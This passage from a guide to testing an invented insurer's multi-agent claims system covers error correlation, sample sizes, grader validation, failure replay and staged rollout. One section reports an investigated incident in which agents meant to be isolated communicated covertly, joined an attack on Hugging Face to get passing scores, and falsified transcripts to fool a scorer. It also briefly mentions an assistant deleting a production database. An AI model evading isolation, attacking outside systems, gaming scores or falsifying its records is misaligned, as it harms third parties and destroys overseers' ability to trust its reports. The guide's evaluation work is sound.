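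Shared memory creates a stronger link. Suppose the insurer's agents share notes that software wipes each night. On one day in 100, an early mistake enters the notes and spoils a tenth of that day's claims. The system then pays wrongly in 1 of 1,000 claims on average, ten times the limit of one a month. If testers run 500 claims a day for 60 days, they have a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of seeing no bad days, in which case they would almost certainly report 30,000 clean runs. It is safer to conclude from 60 clean days that up to 5% of days could contain a wrongful payment.

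Testers might try to correct for this with the design effect, but they cannot estimate ρ from a record with no failures. The formula also describes how much an average varies, which is an imperfect guide to the chance of seeing no failures. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises care with such formulas when a yes-or-no outcome is rare, and suggests simulating the study instead. Starting every run with fresh memory would remove this link between claims, but the insurer would then be testing agents without the shared notes they use in practice.

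### When checkers share their mistakes

Correlation also affects how much protection a second checker provides. Suppose that two agents each miss 5% of the items that no policy covers. If their misses are independent, both miss an item 0.25% of the time. In general, the joint rate is the product of the two rates plus their covariance, which for equal miss rates gives:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

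With *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss an item is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. If 100 claims a month contain an item they should catch, independent checkers would let through an average of one every four months. Correlated checkers would let through more than two a month, even though each would have the same miss rate as an independent checker when tested alone.

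*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Three studies from 2026 measured how far those models' errors still coincide: *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli), and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana). The last column applies each correlation to two checkers that miss 5% each.

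| Study | Models and task | Average error correlation | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 15 models, mixed questions | 0.46 | 2.4% |
| Chen | 15 models, harder exam questions | 0.38 | 2.1% |
| Kohli | 9 models, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Pairs from the same family, true or false claims | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Pairs from different families, true or false claims | 0.26 | 1.5% |

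The last column is only a rough guide, because none of these studies tested insurance agents and many of the models had error rates well above 5%. Gorbett and colleagues' figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activations, though correlations between the models' written answers were similar. Still, every value in the last column is at least six times the 0.25% expected if errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, so correlation may increase as models improve.

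Choosing a different supplier helps less than the table suggests if the new model is less accurate. If the insurer replaces a same-family checker that misses 5% with one from another family that misses 8%, the correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint miss rate stays at about 2%. Similarly, in Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families changed the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

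Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns. Kohli calculated that nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 were worth about 2.2 independent votes, which is nine divided by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.391. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, although people also disagree on many of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

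Chen proves that with three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three checkers each miss 50 of 1,000 errors, and every pair misses 26 in common, all three could miss as few as 2 or as many as 26. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that the insurer should directly count the errors that all the checkers miss.

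Correlation between agents' errors can reduce the number of spoiled claims. In the earlier example of five agents that each err in 1% of claims, independent errors spoil 4.9% of claims, but errors that always coincided would spoil only 1%. Correlation is harmful when the insurer relies on one agent to catch another's mistake. An ordinary program that compares each payment with the list of approved items may be a better second check than another language model, because it is less likely to fail on the same claims.

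### Comparing two designs

Deciding whether one design is better than another usually takes more runs than a reader might expect. Suppose that one arrangement of the insurer's agents fails in 2% of claims and another in 1%. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. Each design then needs

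*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs, where 1.96 reflects the 5% and 0.84 the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.01, the answer is about 2,300. Telling a rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 runs of each design, or nearly two years of claims.

The insurer's composition claim now looks much weaker. Wrongful payments fell from 9 to 5 in 10,000 claims after the coverage check was moved. If the move had made no difference, chance would still split 14 wrongful payments at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. Five wrongful payments in 10,000 claims also would not establish that the true rate is below 10 per 10,000, because the 95% upper bound is about 10.5.

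Running both designs on the same claims can reduce the number of runs needed, because neither design can then do better just by receiving easier claims. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) calculates the reduction for a customer service benchmark on which agents succeed about half the time. Detecting an improvement of ten percentage points takes 388 tasks per design if each design gets its own tasks, but 249 if both attempt the same ones.

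Comparing many designs also increases the chance of false positives. Nine arrangements form 36 pairs, so at the 5% level testers should expect one or two apparent differences even if all nine perform equally well. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) looked for the best way for an agent to recover from a failure, with 32 runs of each option at 12 decision points. Only one option was a clear winner, and that result did not hold after correction for the number of comparisons. Options typically differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and confirming differences that small would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each option.

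### Are reported gains from coordination just noise?

Richard and colleagues cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's comparison of ten coordination designs as evidence that seven had effects smaller than the noise between runs, but the comparison supports a narrower conclusion.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy built two ways for agents to share notes about failed attempts, and compared them with agents that shared nothing. All three versions used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 retail customer service tasks. On the first attempt there were no notes to share, so the versions should have performed equally well. Yet one beat another by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant gap. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the gap was 3 points in the other direction.

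The two most nearly identical versions differed by 5 points in the combined results, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared this interval with ten published gains and found that seven were below 12 points. The ten gains come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and sample sizes, and one of the seven is a text-similarity score, not a success rate. The researchers present the comparison as "motivation only" and say that any of the gains may be real in its original setting. They did not measure how much those systems vary between runs.

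The 12-point figure is not a fixed threshold either. The same model showed gaps of about zero on airline tasks, although the researchers ran only 30 of those tasks. The interval also narrows as the number of tasks grows, so a larger experiment could detect a smaller gain. The researchers calculated that about 1,000 tasks attempted by both designs would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

The failed replication is more useful to a tester than the count of seven in ten. Before comparing two designs, the insurer can test the current design twice, as if it were two designs, and measure the difference between the results. If that difference is as large as the improvement the insurer hopes to find, the comparison needs more runs.

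### Ways to need fewer runs

An insurer that can't afford 30,000 runs has several alternatives, each of which replaces some of the runs with an assumption.

Testers could concentrate on dangerous conditions. Suppose that repair shops add items after the coverage check in 2% of claims, and that wrongful payments occur only in those claims. The overall rate of wrongful payments is then below 1 in 10,000 if fewer than 0.5% of claims with late additions lead to one. Testers could show this with 600 runs that all include late additions and produce no wrongful payments. If late additions actually occur in 4% of claims, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000. The runs would also miss any wrongful payments in claims without late additions.

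*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* makes this approach more rigorous for conventional software. Sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion, so the method first proves mathematically that most inputs can't cause a failure, then samples only the rest. The insurer could prove some failures impossible by enforcing rules in software, but nobody can prove in this way how a language model will interpret an estimate.

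Another option is to divide a failure into steps. A wrongful payment might require the settlement agent to accept an excluded item and the payment agent to then overlook it. About 370 clean tests of each step would show, with 95% confidence overall, that both failure rates are below 1%. If the steps fail independently, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the insurer needs about 740 tests to show this instead of 30,000. But if a confusingly written estimate causes both agents to fail in 1% of claims, and neither fails otherwise, the combined rate is also 1%, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent.

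Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study this method for dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in stages. They assume that an agent's chance of success at each stage, whatever has happened before, is no higher than it was in the test. They call this the transport assumption and note that the tests don't check it. The result also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. In their example, ten clean tests of each of four stages are enough to bound the risk of completion below 1% for 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

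Stress tests can be more efficient still if they separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign of attacks that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Surviving this campaign once is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign breaks 85% of safe systems instead of 10%, surviving it five times is less informative than surviving the original once. The insurer would have to know both percentages, and Kaur's are hypothetical.

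Runs of an earlier version of the system can also count toward the total. If that version produced 20,000 clean runs, another 10,000 would complete the 30,000, provided that the new version behaves like the old one. Runs from a single-chain deployment need more care. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that clean runs under human review bound the failure rate with the reviewer present, while the operator needs the rate without one. Suppose that an employee approved those 20,000 payments and caught nine in ten of the agents' mistakes. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.015% for the agents and employee together, but 0.15% for the agents alone. The insurer could learn more by counting how often the employee corrected the agents.

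Finally, the insurer could try to demonstrate a less strict limit. Showing that the system makes no more than 10 wrongful payments a month takes a tenth as many runs as showing that it makes no more than one, and the $5,000 ceiling on repairs would limit the loss from ten payments to $50,000. This may be the most honest choice for a small insurer. It depends on the ceiling holding for every payment, which software can enforce, and on the board accepting the loss.

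### Failures that nobody has thought of

Most of these reductions in test runs depend on knowing where failures come from. Testers can oversample late additions only if they know that late additions are dangerous, and they can divide a failure into steps only if they know the steps. Evidence from an earlier system covers only the problems that could arise in that system, and a narrower claim covers only the outcomes that the insurer has named.

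Plain random sampling is less demanding. Thirty thousand independent clean runs would bound the rate of wrongful payments from every cause present in the tests, including causes nobody had foreseen. The bound would not cover bargaining by repair shops' agents if the tests ran before those agents arrived, or the disclosure of customers' bank details if the testers looked only at payments.

Even when random tests reveal unknown failures, there may be too many kinds to repair one by one. Suppose a system has 1,000 hidden faults, and each spoils one claim in a million, with no overlap. Together they spoil 1 claim in 1,000, so 30,000 runs would reveal about 30 failures, nearly all with different causes. Repairing those 30 faults would lower the failure rate by only 3% and leave the other 970 undiscovered.

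## Checking the records, the graders and the causes of failure

Thirty thousand clean runs support an upper limit on the rate of wrongful payments only if somebody would have noticed a wrongful payment among them. That depends on what the records contain, who wrote them, and how reliably the person or model grading them detects failures. When a run fails, the insurer has to find the cause before it can repair the system.

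### A minimum record for one payment

An assessor who selects a payment should be able to find out who asked for it, under what authority, on what information, and with what effect. Ordinary logs often leave some of this out. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls it the "container fallacy" to assume that an auditor's questions can be answered simply because logs exist. One of its examples is the deletion of a production database in July 2025 by a coding assistant from the software company Replit. Public accounts document the deletion, but no single record shows which rule allowed it.

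*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes seven things to record whenever an agent changes something outside its own system. The table applies them to a $1,840 payment by the invented insurer.

| What to record | Entry for this payment | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Payment agent, third running copy, with a grant that traces back to a named employee | Authorisation software |
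| Rule and decision | Payment rules, version 12: allowed | Authorisation software |
| Information at the time | Digital fingerprints of the claim file, policy and shared notes as the agent read them | Database |
| Proposed action | Pay $1,840 to a named repair shop for a bumper, a headlamp and a gearbox | Payment system |
| Checks and exceptions | Below the $5,000 cap; no exception requested | Payment system |
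| Outside effect | Transfer number and time | Bank |
| Link to the trace | Numbers of the messages that led to the payment, with a signature | Message relay |

For a group of agents, the insurer should also record which items the coverage agent approved and when. The gearbox would then stand out, because the payment lists three items and the approval only two. Software can use the same entries to run the trace contracts described earlier.

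Koch and Wellbrock derived their list from 24 earlier sources and did not test it. The insurer could test it before launch by giving an outside auditor the records of 50 random payments and counting how many of the four questions the auditor can't answer. Solozobov used software to run a similar test on 140 invented cases. The records supplied 85.0% of the required information for single agents on one platform, 67.5% for groups on one platform, and 53.6% for groups working across platforms. These percentages mean little by themselves, because the cases weren't real and he wrote the scoring rules. But groups plausibly do worse, because each handoff is another chance to lose track of who authorised what.

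### Records outside the agents' reach

None of the entries in the table comes from an agent. If the coverage agent writes "policy in force", its message shows what the other agents read, but not whether it looked at the policy. The policy database's own log can show that. The insurer needs both records, and the agents must not be able to alter the database log.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700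 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

OpenAI planned to run a large number of single agents, but 1,200 of them formed a multi-agent system that nobody had designed, so their results were no longer independent observations. An assessor working from the plan would still have described them as single agents, so testers have to check whether agents are isolated.

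The agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, so that the transcripts showed different actions from those the agents had taken. All the cases found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did this to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had not set up such a scorer. Agents may have a similar reason to falsify their transcripts in an organisation that does grade them.

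Comparing records from different places can reveal gaps. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in their transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though gaps within the transcripts reduced the share they could see to a little over 90%. The insurer could take 100 transfers from its bank statement and look for each in the agents' traces, then take 100 payments reported in the traces and look for each on the statement. A transfer without a trace would mean that records are missing, while a reported payment without a transfer would mean that the payment failed or the report is false.

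### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.

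Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents for most of the reading. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining 5% of agents in the incident. They produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not notice any analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

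There are also reasons to question the investigation's independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from the company. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging future invitations affected their drafting and redaction decisions. But they say that METR took no payment, that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the report, and that they stand by those conclusions "even in light of these tradeoffs".

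This openness is to their credit, but outsiders can't check the redactions. The counts of agents and messages deserve the most confidence because the message board and the transcripts support each other. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it relies more on excerpts that AI analysts selected.

### How model-based graders go wrong

The insurer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its staff can't read the traces of 10,000 claims a month, so it will probably use a language model to grade them against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

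A grader may overlook the same mistakes as the agents, since different models' errors are correlated. To check for this, testers could collect 100 faults that the coverage agent caught and 100 that it missed. If the grader misses 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, the second group may just be harder, so testers should also have people grade both. If people do about equally well on the two groups, the grader probably tends to miss the same kinds of faults as the agent.

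Graders also depend heavily on what agents write about their own reasoning. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three models to find the faulty step in the runs of an agent playing a text game. The models found it in 56% to 59% of cases with the agent's stated reasoning, and in 11% to 15% without it. Some of this dependence is legitimate, because the reasoning can contain evidence of the mistake. But a wrong explanation can mislead a grader that relies on it. At the insurer, the settlement agent might write that it accepted the gearbox "because cover was already confirmed", and the grader might agree without checking what the coverage agent had confirmed.

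It is less clear how much the wording of the instructions matters. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to find the decisive mistake in 62 failed runs. The model chose the same step in 71% of cases after the prompt was reworded and in 74% when the original prompt was run twice, so rewording changed the answers about as much as rerunning did. That result covers one model and one rewording, so the insurer should test its own rubric by both rewording it and rerunning it unchanged.

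Graders' errors can also be biased in one direction, and repeated runs won't average out that bias. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, for example, weaker graders too often blamed a defective task when the agent was at fault.

### Validating a grader

To validate a grader, the insurer needs a set of traces with trustworthy labels. Two experienced claims handlers should label each trace without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels. They should have the policy and the bank record, so they don't have to rely on the agents' account.

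Raw agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 traces contain a wrongful payment, a grader that approves everything agrees with the handlers 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The grader that approves everything has a kappa of 0, because chance alone would also produce 98% agreement. A perfect grader has a kappa of 1. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.833 between people and its best grader, which could run code to investigate a failure, compared with 0.929 among the people themselves.

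Human labels can be wrong too, so testers should add cases with known outcomes, such as past claims where a later investigation established the facts and traces in which testers planted an error. Suppose the grader catches 170 of 200 known wrongful payments (85%) and wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 sound ones (2%). If 10 of the month's 10,000 payments are wrongful, the grader would flag about 208 payments, of which only eight or nine would be wrongful.

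The insurer could try to work backwards from the number of flags to the true rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With 208 flags, this gives about 10 wrongful payments. But a false alarm rate based on 20 cases is imprecise, and if it were really 1.5%, the same 208 flags would mean about 70 wrongful payments. So the grader alone can't show that the insurer meets its limit of 10. It is much more useful for choosing which payments people should check. Reviewing 208 files at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole caseload, though the reviewers would miss any wrongful payments the grader passed.

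Planted errors can make a grader look better or worse than it is. Xu and Gao tested a simple classifier that looked only at the words in one step at a time. It found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, which suggests that planted errors often have recognisable wording. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A test using only planted errors would therefore rank the classifier above GPT-4.1, although the classifier found far fewer natural errors, so the insurer should report results for the two kinds separately.

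Testers should also give the grader altered copies of the same traces. They can remove the agents' explanations, or replace them with confident but false ones, while leaving the actions unchanged. If the verdict changes from "fail" to "pass", the grader is judging the explanations more than the actions.

### Tracing an error and proving its cause

Once the insurer has confirmed a wrongful payment, it can trace the information that led to it. In the earlier claim, the intake agent wrote 3 March instead of 8 March, which made a lapsed policy look valid. The trace shows that the intake agent passed the wrong date to the coverage agent, which then passed its approval to the payment agent.

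Such a path can mislead if investigators stop at the source of the information. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, so the error began with that agent and not with the program that supplied the information. Giving a model only a map of which steps depended on which made it better at finding the faulty step in some tests but not in others. Having it also check whether each agent had used its sources correctly raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets examined.

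Even a careful reading doesn't prove a cause. The coverage agent may have ignored the accident date altogether, in which case it would have approved the claim with the right date too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators should test such an explanation by restoring the system to an earlier moment, changing one thing, and letting it run on. The insurer could do this in four steps:

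1. Restore the claim file, notes and tools to the moment before the coverage agent read the intake agent's message, in a copy of the system that can't send money.
2. Let the agents continue 20 times with the original message.
3. Let them continue 20 times with the date changed to 8 March and everything else the same.
4. Compare how often they pay.

If they pay in 18 of the 20 original runs and 1 of the 20 corrected ones, the wrong date raised the chance of payment by about 85 percentage points. If they pay in 18 and 17, there is little evidence that the date mattered, and the insurer should look at how the coverage agent checks dates.

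The runs with the original message are essential because an agent may do better on a second attempt by luck. Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs of back-office agents at random points without correcting anything, and 27.7% of them succeeded. Without the runs with the original message, an investigator could wrongly attribute such successes to the changed message.

The same method works for memory. Suppose the shared notes contain the sentence "This shop's late additions are always fine." Testers can replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length, so that a shorter text can't explain any change in behaviour. They can also keep the words and change their apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical false claims from a model's own thoughts to messages labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. After the move, models explicitly corrected the claims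 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A note may therefore do more harm when an agent takes it for its own earlier conclusion.

A replay is accurate only if the saved copy includes everything that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test system at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that too, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points.

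That experiment shows that agreement between copies isn't enough. It doesn't show how often imperfect copies lead to wrong conclusions, because it used no language model and the final results were the same in every case. The insurer should first replay an unaltered run and compare it with the original. If another company hosts the model, the insurer may be unable to reproduce a run exactly and have to compare the results of many runs instead.

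Correcting the message also doesn't undo the error's earlier consequences. If the intake agent had already closed a second claim because of the wrong date, that claim would stay closed in both sets of runs. To measure the full effect, testers would have to start the runs from a point before the agent misread the date.

### How accurately models find the faulty step

Replay takes many runs, so researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis by having a model read the trace. The usual benchmark, *Who&When* (Zhang et al., 2025), contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failures, created by replaying successful runs and planting an error in each.

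*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on Who&When cases without any special method. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same three 2026 models to compare the simplest method from 2025, in which a model reads the whole trace at once, with its own method, which maps how errors spread between steps.

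| Method | Test cases | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When | 62–63% | 15–18% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, shorter traces | 67% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, longer traces | 82% | 36% |
| *DeFA* (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When | 69–72% | 49–53% |
| Whole trace at once (Deng and colleagues) | 300 cases from *Who&When Pro* | 67–72% | 68–72% |
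| *DeFA* (Deng and colleagues) | 300 cases from *Who&When Pro* | 75–85% | 76–80% |

The best of these results on the original benchmark are about 70% for identifying the responsible agent and about 50% for identifying the exact step. The 82% is less reliable, because the percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues had only 28 longer traces. The higher scores on *Who&When Pro* come mainly from easier cases rather than better methods. With the same models, the simplest method identifies the right step in at least 68% of cases there, compared with at most 18% on the original benchmark.

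Planted errors probably explain part of that rise. Xu and Gao's simple classifier, which read each step's reasoning separately, found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the eight systems behind *Who&When Pro*'s text cases. In one of those two systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models the researchers trained on those cases scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

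Scores on natural failures also depend on labels that people don't always agree on. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts working separately reached an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on the step was 0.91 for customer service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120. A model that disagrees with the label may therefore have found another reasonable answer.

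Canale and Soulis test a diagnosis without labels, by checking whether acting on it makes the run succeed. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over runs that repeated the original action, though its lead over the other models was not statistically significant. For five of the 62 failures, no model proposed an action that led to success. The runs came from single agents handling refunds, recalls and stock, and failures in groups of agents may be harder to diagnose.

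The insurer could use these methods to shortlist suspect steps and then test each one by replay. Automated diagnosis gets the exact step wrong about half the time, so it is too weak to justify blaming a supplier or withholding money from a repair shop.

### When no single agent is responsible

Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. There is at most one such step, but the choice can be arbitrary. The gearbox payment would have stopped if the settlement agent had refused the late addition, or if the payment agent had compared the items with the coverage approval. Replaying the run with either correction would prevent the failure, but under this definition the settlement agent is at fault because it acted first, although nobody had told it to check coverage.

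In other failures, no single correction would prevent the outcome. Suppose approval from either of two checkers is enough for payment, and both wrongly approve an excluded item. If testers correct one checker, the other's approval still releases the money. An investigator who changes one step at a time would conclude that neither checker caused the payment, but correcting both would have stopped it.

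Testers can look for such cases by changing steps in pairs. With one suspect step for each of the five agents, there are five single changes and ten pairs. Testing each 20 times, plus 20 unaltered runs, takes 320 runs for one failure. This is practical for a serious incident but not for every disputed claim, and it would still miss a failure that needs three changes at once.

An emergent failure may contain no faulty step. In the earlier example, where the coverage and settlement agents relied on each other's reviews, perhaps neither agent made a mistake that a better model would avoid. The insurer can still test a change to how they interact, such as requiring one agent to record an explicit approval before the item can go through. If wrongful payments stop in the replayed runs, the insurer has found an effective repair without deciding which agent was at fault.

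## Moving from simulation to live operation and retesting after change

A fix that prevents a failure in replayed runs may not work on next month's claims, which involve new customers, new repair shops and real money. The insurer needs to deploy its agents in a way that limits the damage if its tests were misleading. After launch, it must also decide when old test results no longer apply to the system it runs.

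### Four stages of testing

In their 2025 guide, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real harm than the last. Simulation uses simplified scenarios to give early clues about how the agents interact. Sandboxed testing adds realistic constraints but keeps the system isolated. A pilot gives the agents real work on a small scale, with extra controls. In full deployment, staff monitor for known kinds of failure and use channels such as customer feedback to learn of new ones.

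The guide leaves the conditions for moving between stages to each organisation. The invented insurer might use these:

| Stage | What runs | To enter | To leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The five agents, with invented claims and simulated repair shops | A written record of the system, and a threshold for each assurance claim | The insurer has chosen an arrangement, and testers can explain every serious failure |
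| Sandbox | The launch version, with past claims and copied databases | Fixed models and instructions; an engineer inside the sandbox has tried to reach the internet and the bank, and failed | 3,000 independent runs without a wrongful payment; alarms and shutdown pass their own tests |
| Pilot | 1,000 live claims for repairs of up to $1,000 | A manager on call with authority to stop everything | Wrongful payments fit the sandbox result; the last 500 claims had no more supervision than the final system will have |
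| Monitored deployment | All eligible claims | The board accepts the remaining risk in writing | Back to an earlier stage after specified changes or failures |

Reid and colleagues advise investigating any discrepancy between stages before going further. This should include results that are better than expected. A pilot might have far fewer failures than the sandbox only because staff are quietly correcting the agents.

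No single stage is enough, because every simplification can hide a failure. A simulation that gives an agent three tools can't show that it would choose badly among thirty, and a short test ends before agents have adapted to one another. Adding realism helps, but Reid and colleagues point out that detailed simulations are harder to calibrate. The insurer could build a convincing simulated repair shop and still not know how often real shops add a gearbox.

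### Five kinds of validity in one test

Suppose the sandbox test runs 3,000 past claims and software counts a payment as wrongful if the claim was not marked as covered. This test has a problem with each of the five kinds of validity that Reid and colleagues list.

| Validity | Question | Problem in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | No past claim involved a repair shop's agent that bargained |
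| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard or predict real outcomes? | Nobody has compared the software's count with full investigations by claims handlers |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended thing? | The gearbox payment counts as correct, because the file was marked as covered |
| External | Will the results hold in other settings? | The claims come from a year without a major hailstorm |
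| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The board might end human review because of it |

The construct problem is the most urgent because more runs won't help. The software would miss the gearbox in 30,000 claims just as it did in 3,000. Testers can fix the construct problem by comparing each item paid with the items the coverage agent approved. They can reduce the content problem by adding simulated bargaining, but they need live claims to find out whether the results hold outside the sandbox.

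### Allowing for the gap between tests and use

Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor, *n*, for this gap. If a simulation shows a failure rate *p*, the organisation plans for a rate of *p* × *n*. With two wrongful payments in 1,000 runs and a factor of five, the insurer would plan for ten in 1,000.

The formula gives no useful estimate when testers see no failures, because zero times any factor is zero. The insurer should multiply the upper bound instead. No failures in 3,000 runs gives a bound of 0.1%, and a factor of five raises it to 0.5%, or 50 claims a month, when the insurer's limit is 10. To stay within that limit with the factor applied, the insurer would need 15,000 clean runs.

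Nobody has an empirical basis for choosing five, or any other factor, for multiplying the failure rates seen in testing. Reid and colleagues recommend small factors for well-validated simulations of constrained settings and larger ones for complex settings, but give no numbers. To choose one empirically, researchers would need failure rates from both testing and live use for many multi-agent systems, and in their 2026 framework Reid and colleagues describe real-world data on agent failures as scarce. Using a factor also assumes that live use produces the same failures as testing, only more often, so it can't account for failures that can't happen in the sandbox.

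The insurer can use the pilot to check whether the sandbox bound applies to live claims. Suppose four of the 1,000 pilot claims end in a wrongful payment. If the true rate were 0.1%, the insurer would expect one, and the chance of four or more would be about 2%, so it should doubt that the bound applies. The pilot's rate of 0.4% is below the 0.5% estimate, but its 95% upper bound is about 0.9%, so a factor of five could still be too small.

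Fewer than four wrongful payments in 1,000 claims would be weak evidence that the live rate is within the sandbox bound. If the live rate were 0.2%, double that bound, there would still be an 86% chance of seeing fewer than four.

### Extra supervision during a pilot

Pilots usually have more human supervision than the final system, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems. As with reviewed runs from a single-chain deployment, the insurer has to count the reviewers' corrections too. If the reviewers stopped six wrongful payments besides the four that went out, the agents' own rate of wrongful payments would be 1%, not 0.4%.

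Even that count doesn't remove the bias. If an employee corrects an accident date early in the process, the coverage agent never sees the wrong date, so nobody learns what it would have done with it. If the correction enters the shared notes, the agents may also do better on later claims than they would have done alone.

The insurer could avoid most of this by reviewing each claim only after the agents had finished it without help. The bank would hold the payment for two days while an employee checked it, and the insurer would keep the employee's verdict out of the agents' notes until the pilot ended. Customers would wait slightly longer, but the insurer could measure unsupervised behaviour without paying for every mistake. The $1,000 limit on repairs introduces a different bias, because larger repairs may give shops more reason to bargain. The insurer should raise the limit in steps after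 launch.

### When a sandbox is connected to the real world

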